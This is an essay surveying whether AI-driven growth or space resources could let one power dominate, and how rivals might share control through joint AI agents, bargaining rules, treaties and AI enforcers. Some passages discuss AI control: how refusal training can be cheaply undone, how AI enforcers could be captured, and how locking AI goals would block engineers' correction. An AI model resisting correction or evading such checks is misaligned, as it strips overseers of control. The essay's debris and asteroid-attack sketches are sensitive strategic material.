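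The leader must also be able to do without the rest of the world. No country can currently make advanced chips alone, and Forethought imagines that an abrupt end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third. A country with more than half of world output would still have more than half afterwards, and if its economy was doubling every few months, it would soon make up the loss. It could threaten to stop trading to get terms that preserved its lead.

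Forethought is least sure whether the leader could stop its technology from spreading. American AI companies would have strong reasons to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. An American AI system might teach a German company to build robots in its existing factory, and those robots would build more robots in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to block sales that made the country richer. Forethought considers that unlikely unless a small group seized power, or an American-led bloc set out to leave authoritarian countries behind.

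A reader commenting on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that secrets would be much easier to keep once AI systems did the research, because no human researchers would be left to leak them or to spy on. On this view, even a small country could outgrow everyone else if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and the others did not attack it or cut off its trade. Better secrecy would help a country hide its methods, but rivals could still take apart the products it sold.

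A coalition that outgrew the rest of the world would also set a precedent that could be used against some of its own members. If 51 of 100 equal parties left the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Parties that foresaw this might refuse to join the first coalition. A single country has less to fear, because its government can stop one half of its economy from leaving the other behind.

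Forethought thinks a single company could conceivably do it too, but that this is less likely. Starting with $1 trillion of machinery, the company would need to double it every month for nine months to pass the $400 trillion of physical capital in the rest of the world. Forethought had estimated that machinery would take about a year to double when AI first matched human workers, but later decided that more advanced AI might make faster doubling plausible. The company would also need a monopoly on the best AI and a government willing to let this happen.

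Even a country that outgrew all the others might not stay ahead. Once it reached the limits of technology, it would stop growing and they would catch up. To make its lead permanent, it would have to take resources that nobody else could replace, and most of those are in space.

### Earth, the Sun and the galaxy

A single party could take control at any of three stages. It could dominate Earth, through the most capable AI or through self-replicating machines. If nobody did, one party could capture most of the Sun's energy and use it to launch starships while preventing others from launching theirs. If several parties shared the Sun, one could still try to reach most of the galaxy's stars first.

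The Sun matters so much because less than a billionth of its energy reaches Earth. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculated how quickly people could surround it with a Dyson swarm, a vast number of separate solar collectors in orbit. In their plan, a square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury powers machines that mine the planet. The machines turn the material into more collectors, which reach orbit five years later and power more mining. They use up Mercury in 31 years, most of it in the last four.

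If the last batch takes another five years to put in place, the collecting area grows by a factor of about 40 million billion in 36 years, almost tripling each year on average. At that pace, a rival that started four years late would have to invest about 80 times as much to catch up, or $40 billion to match an original $500 million. If it could not, and each side kept whatever sunlight it was first to collect, the leader would finish with almost 99 per cent. A head start of one year would give the leader 75 per cent, and a head start of one month would give it 52 per cent. Ordinary exponential growth is enough to produce these shares when the prize is finite and one side starts late, even if growth rates don't rise with size.

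Even an unfinished swarm could collect an enormous amount of power. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. A thousandth of that is about 20 billion times what the world consumed in 2019, which *Review and viability of a Dyson swarm* puts at 18.35 trillion watts. If the collectors were one-third efficient, as Armstrong and Sandberg assume, a swarm that caught a thousandth of the Sun's output would supply about 7 billion times the world's consumption. A swarm that tripled every year would reach that size only about six years before it was complete, so a project that had looked harmless for decades could become overwhelming quickly. The timing is highly uncertain, though. *Review and viability of a Dyson swarm* proposes a design based around Mars that might need up to fifty years just to match the world's 2019 consumption.

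The first builder might have other advantages. It could pass off the early stages as asteroid mining, since thin collectors are hard to see from Earth. It could also put its collectors closer to the Sun than anyone else's and block its rivals' sunlight.

But a rival with the same technology would have little reason to wait. Waiting a year would mean giving up a tripling, which takes an economy growing at 3 per cent a year about 37 years. Secrecy would also be difficult, because most of the necessary machines don't exist yet and developing them would take a huge research programme. The race might also end before it reached space, since machines that can copy themselves on an asteroid can presumably do so on Earth, where a lead could become decisive sooner. Alternatively, a country that was losing on Earth could put everything it had into space and overtake the leader there.

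Fear of attack could start the race even if nobody wanted the energy. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* argues that defenders must control enough resources to defeat any weapon someone could build from the resources left unclaimed. By that reasoning, a government with no interest in space would still have to claim part of it. A commenter replies that a giant laser in space would be fragile, and that Earth could destroy it for much less than it cost to build. If the commenter is right, defenders could leave more of space unclaimed.

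If several parties had swarms of similar size, none could easily reach most of the galaxy before the others. Whether the first to arrive at a star could hold it depends on how easy star systems are to defend. The second stage therefore looks more likely than the third to produce a single winner. It would do so only if one side got a large head start and the others respected its claims or could not challenge them.

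### Could the first to leave shut everyone else in?

A leader with a short head start might try to lengthen it by stopping rivals from leaving Earth. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025) considers a power that sets up a self-sufficient base in space and then fills the orbits near Earth with debris. On worst-case assumptions, 6,000 tons of millimetre-sized grains would hit each departing rocket ten times on average. If every hit were fatal, a rocket's chance of getting through would be e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. With 60,000 tons, the average would be a hundred hits, and practically no rocket could leave.

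Launching the smaller amount would cost about $6 billion at 2025 prices and take 40 flights of SpaceX's Starship rocket. But Forethought thinks the plan would probably fail. A realistic mixture of debris might have to weigh 10 to 1,000 times as much to have the same effect. Shielding that stopped 99 of every 100 grains would also give a rocket facing ten hits a 90 per cent chance of getting through. Small grains soon fall back to Earth, so the attacker would have to keep replacing them while other countries tried to destroy its launch sites. A power strong enough to defeat that response could probably have dominated Earth without the debris.

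Launching from the Moon would take less energy, but rocks thrown from there would not settle into a low orbit by themselves. The attacker would have to carry them in steerable craft, which again limits how much it could deliver. Forethought's *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?* does not rule out better ways of blocking launches, and notes that armed forces have probably already studied how to stop missiles as they take off.

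### Must locked-in values prevail everywhere?

*The most important thing we'll ever do* warns that whoever reaches space first could use the resources there to impose their will on everyone else, so that within a century or two only one possible future might remain. But values can become permanent in one place without spreading elsewhere. *How to make the future better* distinguishes the danger that an autocracy uses AI to entrench itself at home from the danger that it comes to dominate the whole world. Preventing one would not necessarily prevent the other.

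Groups with different values can each keep their own values entrenched if each group has enough resources to protect itself and its values don't depend on what the others do. The princes of the Holy Roman Empire tried an arrangement like this in 1555, when the Peace of Augsburg let most of them choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for their own lands. Catholics insisted on an exception that required bishops who ruled territory to give up their office if they left the Church.

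This exception was especially important in Cologne, whose archbishop was one of the seven electors who chose the emperor. When the archbishop converted to Protestantism in 1582 and tried to keep his position, Protestants stood to gain a four-to-three majority of electors. Catholic forces drove him out in the war that followed. Rulers could tolerate a neighbour's different faith, but this conversion might have decided who became emperor. In 1648 the Peace of Westphalia made local religion harder to change by fixing most religious rights and property as they had stood in 1624.

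Local lock-in can therefore fail if one region's choices affect the balance of power between all regions. Suppose two regions have permanently fixed their values, but one grows slightly faster because it saves more. On the earlier figures, a difference of one percentage point would give it nearly everything within 500 years. Both regions' values can survive if each region can grow only inside its own borders, because its growth stops once it has used the resources there. Regions therefore seem able to keep different values permanently only if the division of resources between them is also permanent.

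A party might still insist that its values prevail everywhere because it cannot bear what others do in their own territory, as with the two sides that each regarded the other's galaxies as a catastrophe. It might also fear that a single free region could build something able to destroy all the others. That fear gives it a reason to want one rule to apply everywhere, such as a ban on a particular weapon, but the regions could follow that rule and still differ about everything else.

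### The belief that only one side can win

Several leaders have spoken as if the contest over AI will have one winner. Vladimir Putin told students in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world, though he added that nobody should have a monopoly. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in *The Washington Post* in 2024 that the only options were a future led by the United States and its allies and an authoritarian one. The White House titled its July 2025 AI strategy *Winning the Race* and predicted that whoever had the largest AI ecosystem would set the world's standards.

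Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave a clearer reason in January 2025. If export controls kept China from getting millions of advanced chips, he wrote, the United States and its allies might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, because AI systems can help make better ones. This applies the earlier argument about accelerating growth to research.

Others disagreed. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote in August 2025 that the leading models were close in capability, contrary to predictions that one would pull far ahead. In July 2025, China's premier, Li Qiang, warned against letting AI become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies, and proposed an international organisation for AI cooperation. "Winning" can also mean selling the most chips or setting technical standards, and a country could do either while its rivals stayed independent.

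The belief that control of the future is winner-take-all can do harm even if it is false. Suppose A and B could share a prize equally forever, which is worth 0.5 to each. A war would destroy a fifth of the prize, and whoever attacked first would have a 0.6 chance of winning. Attacking first is worth 0.48, and waiting to be attacked is worth 0.32. If each were sure that the other would share, neither would attack. But if A thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that B will attack first, A expects less than 0.48 from sharing and does better to attack.

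A can reach this point without believing that the contest must have one winner. It only has to suspect that B believes this, because B would then expect any division to fail and would want to move first. B can reason about A in the same way. Leaders who say that only one side can win give their rivals grounds for this suspicion, even if they are mainly trying to get money from a parliament or investors. If war were more destructive, both sides would accept a higher risk of being attacked before they stopped sharing. If it would destroy three tenths of the prize, A would keep sharing until it thought the chance of an attack was above 36 per cent.

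The same belief could also lead risk-averse rivals to seek an early deal, but only if they think the deal can survive after one of them pulls ahead. A government that believes power cannot stay divided has no reason to make concessions in return for a promise to divide it.

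## Can several parties share control of the future?

Rivals who doubt that power will stay divided could leave it in one place and share the benefits. A company has one chief executive, but thousands of shareholders can split its profits. Similarly, there may be room for only one supreme power over the world, or singleton, but it could serve a mixture of many people's goals. Bostrom suggests that the inhabitants of a singleton, or their elected representatives, could decide its goals. The singleton could even be a superintelligent machine that kept the peace and otherwise left people alone, so that they hardly noticed it.

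A joint agent is one AI system built to pursue an agreed combination of several parties' goals. If A and B handed all their weapons and factories to a joint agent, neither would have to fear that the other would use them. But they would first have to agree on which goals the agent should pursue, and each would need some assurance that the other could not take over the agent.

### One system or two?

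Developers could also keep their AI systems separate and train them to get along. But the Center on Long-Term Risk thinks systems trained independently might clash because they learned different ideas of a fair offer. It points to experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. Average offers from Western university students are usually between 42 and 48 per cent, but averages across fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25 to 57 per cent. If AI systems varied as much, an offer that one considered normal might lead another to fight.

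The systems could not easily settle this themselves, because any standard of fairness would favour one of them and they would have to bargain over which to adopt. Their developers might find it easier to agree on a standard in advance, when they do not yet know whom each one would favour.

Making separate systems compatible takes relatively little effort, and neither developer gains by backing out, since both lose if their systems clash. A joint agent would remove the need for AI systems to bargain, but the developers would have to merge their teams and govern the result together. The Center prefers a joint agent, but expects many developers to choose compatible systems because of the extra effort a joint agent requires. It expects rival governments to be especially reluctant to merge their projects, and knows of no case in which rivals did so just to avoid a clash of this kind.

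### Adding goals or multiplying them

Suppose A and B both have resource-linear values and want the same galaxies. A simple way to combine their goals is to give each a weight and have a joint agent maximise the weighted sum. If A's weight is 0.51 and B's is 0.49, moving a galaxy from B to A always raises the total, so A gets everything. With equal weights, every division has the same total, so the agent has no reason to prefer an even split to giving one side everything.

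*Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) contrasts adding people's values with multiplying them, a rule known as the Nash product. If A gets a share x and B gets the rest, the product x(1 − x) is largest when each has half and zero when either has nothing.

Bargainers usually choose the split that maximises the product of their gains over what each would get without a deal. In the running example, war is worth 0.48 to A and 0.32 to B, so the agent would maximise (x − 0.48)(0.68 − x), where x is A's share. The product is largest when x is 0.58, the middle of the bargaining range.

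| A's share | Weighted sum (0.51 for A, 0.49 for B) | Product of gains over war |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.0036 |
| 0.58 | 0.502 | 0.0100 |
| 0.66 | 0.503 | 0.0036 |
| 1.00 | 0.510 | None, because B would rather fight |

The share that maximizes the product also does not depend on the units in which each side reports its values. If B doubled all its numbers, a weighted sum would give everything to B instead of A, while the product would still be largest when A's share was 0.58. But B could gain by exaggerating its strength. If B persuaded A that war was worth 0.40 to B, the share for A that maximizes the product would fall to 0.54.

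A weighted sum works better when the parties' values are less opposed. With logarithmic values and weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it gives A 60 per cent of the galaxies. In Tomasik's contest over stars and planets, equal weights give each faction the resource it values more. The choice of rule matters most when both sides have linear values and want the same thing, which is also when they have the least to gain from trade.

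Neither rule can satisfy two parties that each see no value in less than 60 per cent of the galaxies. Their joint agent could instead toss a coin once, at the start, and serve the winner from then on. The loser of this lottery would have little left to fight with, because the agent would already hold both sides' forces.

### An agreement that contains a bet

Rivals may also disagree about facts. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) imagine that Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values the whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90 per cent sure it will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green.

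Suppose a robot must divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure the cake is red, and Bob is 90% sure it is green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the second rule before they see the cake, although one of them will end up with nothing.

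A robot that gave Alice and Bob fixed weights could not follow this rule. If Alice's weight were between one third and two thirds, it would always halve the cake. Outside that range, it would always give the whole cake to the same person. At exactly one third or two thirds, it could choose between these two options, but either Alice or Bob would still do worse than under the bet.

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, proved that an efficient robot must instead multiply each person's weight by the probability that person gave to what the robot has observed. Suppose Alice and Bob start with weights of 0.5 each and the cake is red. Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Alice now has nine tenths of the total weight, so the robot gives her the cake. If she and Bob had held the same beliefs, their relative weights would never have changed.

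The robot therefore gives more influence over its goals to the party that predicts better, and over many observations the imbalance can become extreme. If the parties start with equal weights, and one gives a probability of 60 per cent to each thing that happens while the other gives it 40 per cent, their weights will be in a ratio of about 58 to 1 after ten observations. If their values are also linear, the better predictor gets all the galaxies even if the robot divides them after only one such observation. Two parties could willingly sign an agreement that produces a single winner because each expects to be that winner.

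Critch and Russell warn that this would help negotiations only if both parties still honoured the agreement once they knew who had won the bet. As with a lottery, A and B could make the loser less likely to fight by betting only the 0.20 that a war would destroy.

The theorem also assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Alice knew that Bob had seen the recipe, she should change her forecast instead of betting against him. Critch suggests that she might give up some weight in return for what Bob knows. Critch also notes that parties might lie about their beliefs, and that efficiency does not ensure fairness. An agent that ignored Bob completely would be efficient too, since nobody could help Bob without taking something from Alice.

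### What each side would have to check

Two AI systems could merge in stages. Their owners would agree on a design for a joint agent, build it at a site both could watch, transfer resources to it gradually, and shut down the old systems once it was stronger than either of them.

If the parties build the agent together, neither has to trust a program written by the other. But developers train goals into modern AI systems instead of writing them as a formula. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that a system's standards for accepting a deal may exist only implicitly in what it has learned. Two teams could watch every step of the training and still fail to notice that the agent had learned to favor one of them.

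Each side would also have to check that the other had withheld nothing. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses the similar problem of how the United States could reassure rivals that it would not use a decisive strategic advantage to destroy them as independent states. Its rivals would need to know that the AI systems they could see would refuse to help with such an attack, and that no other powerful systems were hidden from them. Ruling out secret systems might require tracking most of the country's large stocks of computing power.

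One inspection would not be enough, because anyone with access to a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse requests. AI systems also help build their successors. Each generation would have to refuse to work on any successor that lacked the same restrictions, and nobody yet knows how to make even one generation refuse reliably.

### Four ways to hold a deal together

If A and B keep separate forces, something has to stop each from taking the other's share. Forethought describes four mechanisms that might enforce a deal between great powers, and thinks they could work in combination.

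Under balanced growth, both sides expand in proportion, and each punishes small violations before they add up. This works only if each side can see the other's resources and capabilities, both care enough about future cooperation, and no single violation can be decisive. The American and Soviet treaties on nuclear weapons similarly relied on satellites and inspections to monitor each side's arsenal. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty also limited defences, so that both countries stayed vulnerable to retaliation.

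An AI version of this idea is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a 2025 proposal in which each power keeps the ability to disable the other's AI projects. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) objects that the plan depends on seeing how close a rival is to superintelligence, which is harder than proponents acknowledge.

A hidden advance could defeat monitoring, but only if it offered a good enough chance of winning. Suppose A has half the prize and secretly develops a technology that might let it take the rest. If the attempt fails, B's retaliation will leave A with a fifth. With linear values, A should try if its chance of success is above 37.5 per cent. If failure would leave A with nothing, that threshold rises to 50 per cent, or to about 92 per cent with the logarithmic values in Forethought's example. Inspectors therefore do not have to find everything,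 but their job is much harder when the parties are willing to gamble.

Alternatively, the parties could make an agreement for a fixed term and then renew it, for example by dividing only the resources they expect to use in the next 20 years. They would have to verify compliance during each term, but they would not have to settle questions they did not yet understand. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because nobody knew how valuable Antarctica's resources would be.

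When a temporary agreement comes up for renewal, the stronger side can demand more. In Forethought's example, an even split gives each power 5,000 units. Suppose instead that they will bargain again once one of them has a 90 per cent chance of winning everything, and that they will then split the gains from a deal equally. Each is equally likely to be the stronger power, which will get 6,989 units, leaving 3,011 for the weaker one. Before they know which they will be, each values that prospect the same as a guaranteed 4,587 units, so they lose fairly little by waiting. If the stronger power will have a 99 per cent chance, the prospect is worth only about 2,050 units. Both sides would also have a reason to race for the lead as the deadline approached, and the agreement might collapse before it expired.

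The parties could also use AI systems to bind their own side. A government might put such a system in charge of retaliation, so that it would respond to a violation even when its leaders no longer saw any point. It might also let the system damage the government's own assets if the government broke the deal. Patell and Guest suggest several versions:

- weapons that can fire only after an attack, or that stop working inside a rival's borders
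- a switch that cuts power to the country's military data centres if it strikes first
- AI chips that a country uses remotely but keeps in a place where someone else could destroy them

The chips would serve as a bond that the owner could keep using. An attacker would have to capture them while attacking its rival. But the penalty could become trivial as the economy grew. If the economy doubled ten times, a bond initially worth a tenth of it would end up worth about a ten-thousandth. A rival might also fake evidence of a first strike to switch off the other side's defences, and either side could build new weapons that lacked the restrictions.

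Accepting a large loss in advance would not prove a state's good intentions. Patell and Guest show that an aggressive state would accept it too, because it has even more to gain from avoiding a war until it is strong enough to win. Only a penalty for breaking its promise changes what such a state will do.

Rivals may not need complete reassurance, though. Suppose B values war at 0.32 and its share under the deal at 0.5, and would get nothing if A seized everything. B should keep the peace as long as it thinks the chance of A seizing everything is below 36 per cent. Patell and Guest add that the restraint might only have to last until the weaker side caught up.

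Finally, A and B could build an enforcer together. Forethought imagines an impartial military, controlled by AI systems and strong enough to deter either side from breaking the treaty. Both sides would have to verify its goals and make sure that nobody could change them.

The danger is that whoever captured the enforcer could gain everything. Suppose governments A and B each have 40 units of military strength and the enforcer has 20. If A attacks, the enforcer sides with B, giving B an advantage of 60 to 40. If A captures the enforcer first, A has that advantage instead. Making the enforcer stronger would deter attacks but also make it more valuable to capture. Requiring both governments to approve its actions would make it harder to capture, but would also let a government that broke the agreement veto its own punishment.

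Forethought thinks a jointly designed AI enforcer could in principle be tamper-proof and easy to verify. That seems optimistic because developers still cannot make their systems reliably refuse requests.

| Device | What the parties must be able to see | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced growth with retaliation | Each other's resources and capabilities | One side breaks away in secret |
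| Agreements renewed in stages | Compliance during each term | Both sides race to be stronger at renewal |
| AI systems that bind their own side | How those systems will behave, and that no unrestricted ones exist | Tampering, false alarms or hidden replacements |
| A jointly built enforcer | The enforcer's goals and who can change them | One side captures it |

The two powers could also become more dependent on each other by merging functions that each now performs separately. Forethought compares this with the early members of the European Union, which gradually combined their trade policies and, in many cases, their currencies, partly to make war between them less thinkable. Forethought is more hopeful than not that some mixture of these methods would work, but fears that leaders might find them too strange to trust.

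### Developing AI together

Two rivals could run one AI project together instead of watching each other's. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose that the U.S. and Chinese governments combine a leading laboratory from each country and make the combined lab the best in the world.

They argue that ordinary disarmament would not work for AI. A country that gives up missiles can spend the money on something more useful, but one that gives up advanced AI also loses new medicines and economic growth. But a leader can share an AI model without giving up its own copy, so a country that has fallen behind could catch up at once. The two governments could promise to share their best models, but neither could be sure the other was not keeping a better one secret. If the joint laboratory was always ahead of everyone else, both would know they had the best model.

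The laboratory would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version, each suited to its country's politics and values. The two countries would also divide the computing power for running the models roughly equally. Having the same model would help a country little if it could run only one copy for every 10,000 its rival ran.

This plan would share development but leave each country with its own AI systems, so it would not create a joint agent. The plan is weakest in assuming that the laboratory could stay ahead. Each country would receive all of the laboratory's discoveries, so a secret national project could start from the best model and would only have to improve on it. Both governments would still need to look for hidden data centres. Goldstein and Salib want them to put their AI investments into the joint laboratory, which would make a large secret project harder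 to staff and supply, but not impossible.

Governments have pooled major technical projects before. The Center on Long-Term Risk mentions Britain's wartime agreement to work with the United States on the atomic bomb, the particle physics laboratory CERN, and the International Space Station. In each case the partners cooperated mainly because they lacked money or expertise. CERN may also have helped build trust in Europe after the war, but none of these projects required two rivals to give up a chance of dominating each other.

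### The danger of agreeing too early

Power-sharing deals are easiest to make while both sides are unsure who will win, but that is also when they know least about what they are giving up. Forethought distinguishes regretting the loss of a fair gamble from discovering that the gamble was unwise from the start. For example, a government might find its gamble unwise because it signed away resources without understanding what they were for, or designed a joint agent around a moral view that its citizens later rejected.

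The methods that make a deal secure would also make such mistakes hard to correct. If each generation of AI systems protected the goals of the next, engineers could no longer change an AI system's goals, which is a main safeguard against accidents. Patell and Guest warn that the same technology could make malicious principles permanent as easily as good ones.

Bostrom describes another danger of putting everything under one authority. When an ordinary state fails, its people can emigrate, its neighbours can intervene, and it can copy better ideas from abroad. If a singleton fails, there may be no other society to help or to imitate, unless it has deliberately preserved some variety within itself.

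Suppose every AI system has a 10 per cent chance of a flaw that ruins whatever it controls. A joint agent would have a 10 per cent chance of ruining everything. With two separate systems, each controlling half and with unrelated flaws, the chance of losing everything falls to 1 per cent, but there is an 18 per cent chance of losing half. The average loss is the same, so separate systems are safer for risk-averse parties but no better for parties whose utility is linear in resources. This calculation also understates the risk of separate systems, because it leaves out the possibility that a flawed system attacks the sound one.

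Forethought suggests that the parties could agree in advance on a future AI model with the power to cancel a badly conceived deal. But whoever was losing would always have a reason to call the deal a mistake, and each added way to cancel it would make it less dependable. Forethought also suggests settling only who owns which resources and leaving their use for later. This seems more practical for rival powers, since they could remove a reason to fight without first agreeing on what a good future would look like. It would not work if one party objected to what another did with its share.

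### First steps between governments

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, but the meeting produced no joint statement. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they did not announce any way to verify compliance.

The Center for American Progress, a US think tank, has proposed a more detailed agenda. It wants the two governments to set up an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns, define which threats would require them to slow down, and compare how each uses tests and restrictions to control the pace of development. It also wants them to declare advances in AI alignment a public good.

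A hotline could stop an accident from starting a war, and talks about testing might eventually lead to inspections. But neither the understanding reached in Lima nor these proposals would divide computing power, limit how far one country could get ahead, or give either country a say in the goals of the other's AI systems. Balanced growth, probably the most familiar of Forethought's four devices, would require each government to let the other count its chips and monitor its largest AI projects.

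## Could territories in a divided universe be defended?

Two rivals that rely on inspecting each other's data centres have to keep inspecting for as long as their deal lasts. A division of territory could last without inspectors or trust if holding territory took far fewer resources than seizing it.

Suppose A and B each hold a galaxy worth 1. If A attacked, it would have a 0.3 chance of capturing B's galaxy, and half of that galaxy's value would survive the war, so A could expect to capture 0.15 in value. If the attack used up resources worth 0.2, A would not attack even if B had no way of punishing it. If the attack used up only 0.05, A would attack unless a threat or a binding promise stopped it. Whether the border is stable depends on what weapons can do across the distance between the two sides.

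### A war between two galaxies

In November 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge published an analysis of this question, which Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours presented in 2026. Millidge imagines a war between two civilisations that each use the energy of a whole galaxy and have nothing useful left to invent. Neither can travel or send signals faster than light. One holds the Milky Way and the other holds Andromeda, about 2.5 million light years away. Most galaxies are much further apart, so this example favours the attacker. Millidge considers three kinds of weapon.

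Lasers give no warning, because nothing can arrive ahead of their light. If the stars of a whole galaxy powered one attack, the beams might deliver 10³⁵ watts. Blowing the Earth apart takes about 10³² joules, so that would take around a thousandth of a second. (Wiblin says a few microseconds, which is too short for these figures.)

But the attacker sees where a target was 2.5 million years ago, and its beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. Stars and planets move predictably enough to hit after such a delay, but a habitat can change course. If a habitat altered its speed by just 1 metre per second soon after the attacker's last view of it, it could end up about 160 billion kilometres from where the attacker expected, over 1,000 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. A beam 300 kilometres in radius would have to cover roughly 3 × 10¹⁷ spots to be sure of hitting it. At a thousand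 shots a second, that would take about nine million years, and the habitat could move again in the meantime.

Millidge therefore expects a cautious civilisation to avoid living around stars. It would extract their hydrogen and spread it among billions of mobile habitats, each with fuel for billions of years. This dispersal would make the civilisation hard to attack effectively.

Projectiles can hit moving targets because they can search for them and steer as they approach. At 90 per cent of the speed of light, each kilogram of projectile carries as much energy as a 28-megaton bomb. But light from the launch would reach the defender about 280,000 years before the projectile did. At 99 per cent of the speed of light, the warning would be about 25,000 years.

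The defender could also deflect the projectile instead of destroying it. A sideways push of a third of a metre per second, a year before impact, would make it miss by 10,000 kilometres. Light striking a one-tonne projectile from the side could give it three times that sideways speed using less than a hundred-millionth of the energy needed to launch it. A real laser would waste much of its light, but even if it wasted nearly all of it, the defender would still use less energy than the attacker used for the launch.

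The attacker could respond with swarms of small, cold projectiles that steer back on course. The defender would then have to blind their sensors or keep pushing them off course until they ran out of fuel. All of this requires the defender to see the projectiles coming. Millidge thinks telescopes and outposts far outside the galaxy could detect them, but this is less certain than the delay that spoils a laser's aim.

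An invasion fleet must also stop when it arrives. Suppose a ship arrives at half the speed of light and brakes with a rocket whose exhaust leaves at a tenth of the speed of light. It would need 242 tonnes of fuel for every tonne it landed, and all of that fuel would have to be accelerated at the start. Its exhaust would point towards the defender and could be visible for thousands of years. A magnetic sail could slow the ship without fuel, by dragging against thin gas, but it would also give off radiation. Any ships that survived would then face an enemy with all its industry nearby. An invasion therefore makes sense only after long bombardment has broken the defences.

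Millidge concludes that conquering a well-prepared galaxy would use more resources than the attacker would gain. Wiblin points out that even an AI that wanted only paperclips would make more of them by using its own galaxy and leaving its neighbour alone. The two main exceptions are an attacker that values the other side's destruction for its own sake and one that catches a young civilisation still living around its stars.

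### Could anyone build the laser?

Every laser beam spreads as it travels, however well made the laser is. The radius of its spot is about 1.22 × wavelength × distance ÷ aperture, where the aperture is the width of the mirror or group of emitters that sends the beam. With a wavelength of one micrometre, an aperture of 5,000 kilometres would produce a spot nearly 6 million kilometres in radius at the distance of Andromeda. An aperture thousands of kilometres across is therefore far too small to hit a target a few hundred kilometres wide in another galaxy, although Millidge suggests it would be enough.

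A spot with a radius of 300 kilometres would require an aperture about 96 million kilometres wide, or 0.64 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. A swarm of collectors around a star could cover a disc that wide, although nobody could build a single mirror of that size. The emitters would have to work together with errors much smaller than a micrometre and fill most of the disc. If they covered only a tenth of it, only about a tenth of the power would land in the spot.

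The weapon therefore needs most of a star's infrastructure, but still seems physically possible. A swarm that used all the light of a star like the Sun could blow the Earth apart in about three days. If a whole galaxy fired through the smaller apertures that Millidge proposed, it could destroy the Earth in about a quarter of an hour, even though most of the light would miss. With the correction, attacks on small targets require far more resources, but planets are still vulnerable and scattered habitats are still hard to find.

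### How distance changes the answer

The same calculations give very different results at shorter distances.

| Distance to the target | Age of the aiming information when the beam arrives | Aperture for a 300 km radius | Possible drift after a change of 1 metre per second | Warning of a projectile at 90% of light speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 light hour (within the solar system) | 2 hours | 4.4 metres | 7 km | 7 minutes |
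| 10 light years (nearby stars) | 20 years | 385 km | 630,000 km | 1.1 years |
| 50,000 light years (across the galaxy) | 100,000 years | 1.9 million km | 3.2 billion km | 5,600 years |
| 2.5 million light years (Andromeda) | 5 million years | 96 million km | 158 billion km | 280,000 years |

Within the solar system, a laser with a mirror a few metres wide could reliably hit a habitat that relied on small changes of course to dodge. Slower weapons give more warning. With today's rockets, a missile from Earth would take months to reach Mars, but a city there could not move out of the way.

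Spreading out helps defenders even close to Earth. Inkstick, a security magazine, argues that constellations of thousands of satellites are shifting the balance in orbit towards defence, because an enemy can no longer cut off a country's surveillance or communications by destroying a few large spacecraft. But orbit offers little cover, so a country that still depends on a few satellites has reason to fear a surprise attack.

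Between nearby stars, neither side has an obvious advantage. An attacker 10 light years away would have to fire at about 4 million spots to be sure of hitting a habitat that had changed speed by 1 metre per second. At a thousand shots a second, that would take a little over an hour, but it would take well over a year if the habitat could change speed by 100 metres per second. Millidge expects defenders to keep a slight advantage at this range.

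The astronomer Milan Cirkovic (2018), in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, argues that defenders would be orders of magnitude better at scouting and at supplying and concentrating their forces. He adds that they could destroy a planetary system's movable resources before an invader captured them, and that an invader that wanted raw materials could find billions of undefended stars elsewhere. These are strong arguments against invasion fleets and plunder, but they are less convincing against an attacker that only wants to destroy a rival and has a powerful laser.

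### The case for striking first

The writer Gwern argues in *Colder Wars* that Cold War nuclear deterrence would not work in space. Striking first is tempting when attacks can come from anywhere, do enormous damage, and leave the victim with no defence and little warning. Gwern thinks war in space would meet these conditions even better than nuclear war does.

An attacker could hide in the Kuiper Belt, the region of icy bodies beyond Neptune, and push one of them towards Earth. The belt contains an estimated 70,000 objects more than 100 kilometres wide, and much smaller ones would be deadly. Halley's Comet, which is far smaller than that, has a mass of at least 200 billion tonnes. An attacker with more energy could send a rock from another star at a large fraction of the speed of light. Shattering the rock at the last moment would not help, because the pieces would still hit with almost the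 same total energy.

Acting earlier would help. An explosion a year before impact that sent the pieces outwards at up to 10 metres per second would spread them across a region about 50 times as wide as the Earth, and nearly all would miss. Gwern doubts that defenders would get enough warning, since an attacker could blacken the rock with soot to hide it. The attacker could also fit the rock with a laser to fight off interceptors. The rock's defences would only have to last until impact, while the planet's would have to succeed completely.

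Gwern accepts that a planet has advantages too. Its defences can be deep underground, its oceans can absorb heat, and its lasers can be larger than any a fleet could carry. *Colder Wars* leaves open whether these would be enough against a guided asteroid. Gwern's pessimism is most justified for a civilisation that lives on one planet, which Millidge agrees would be easy to destroy.

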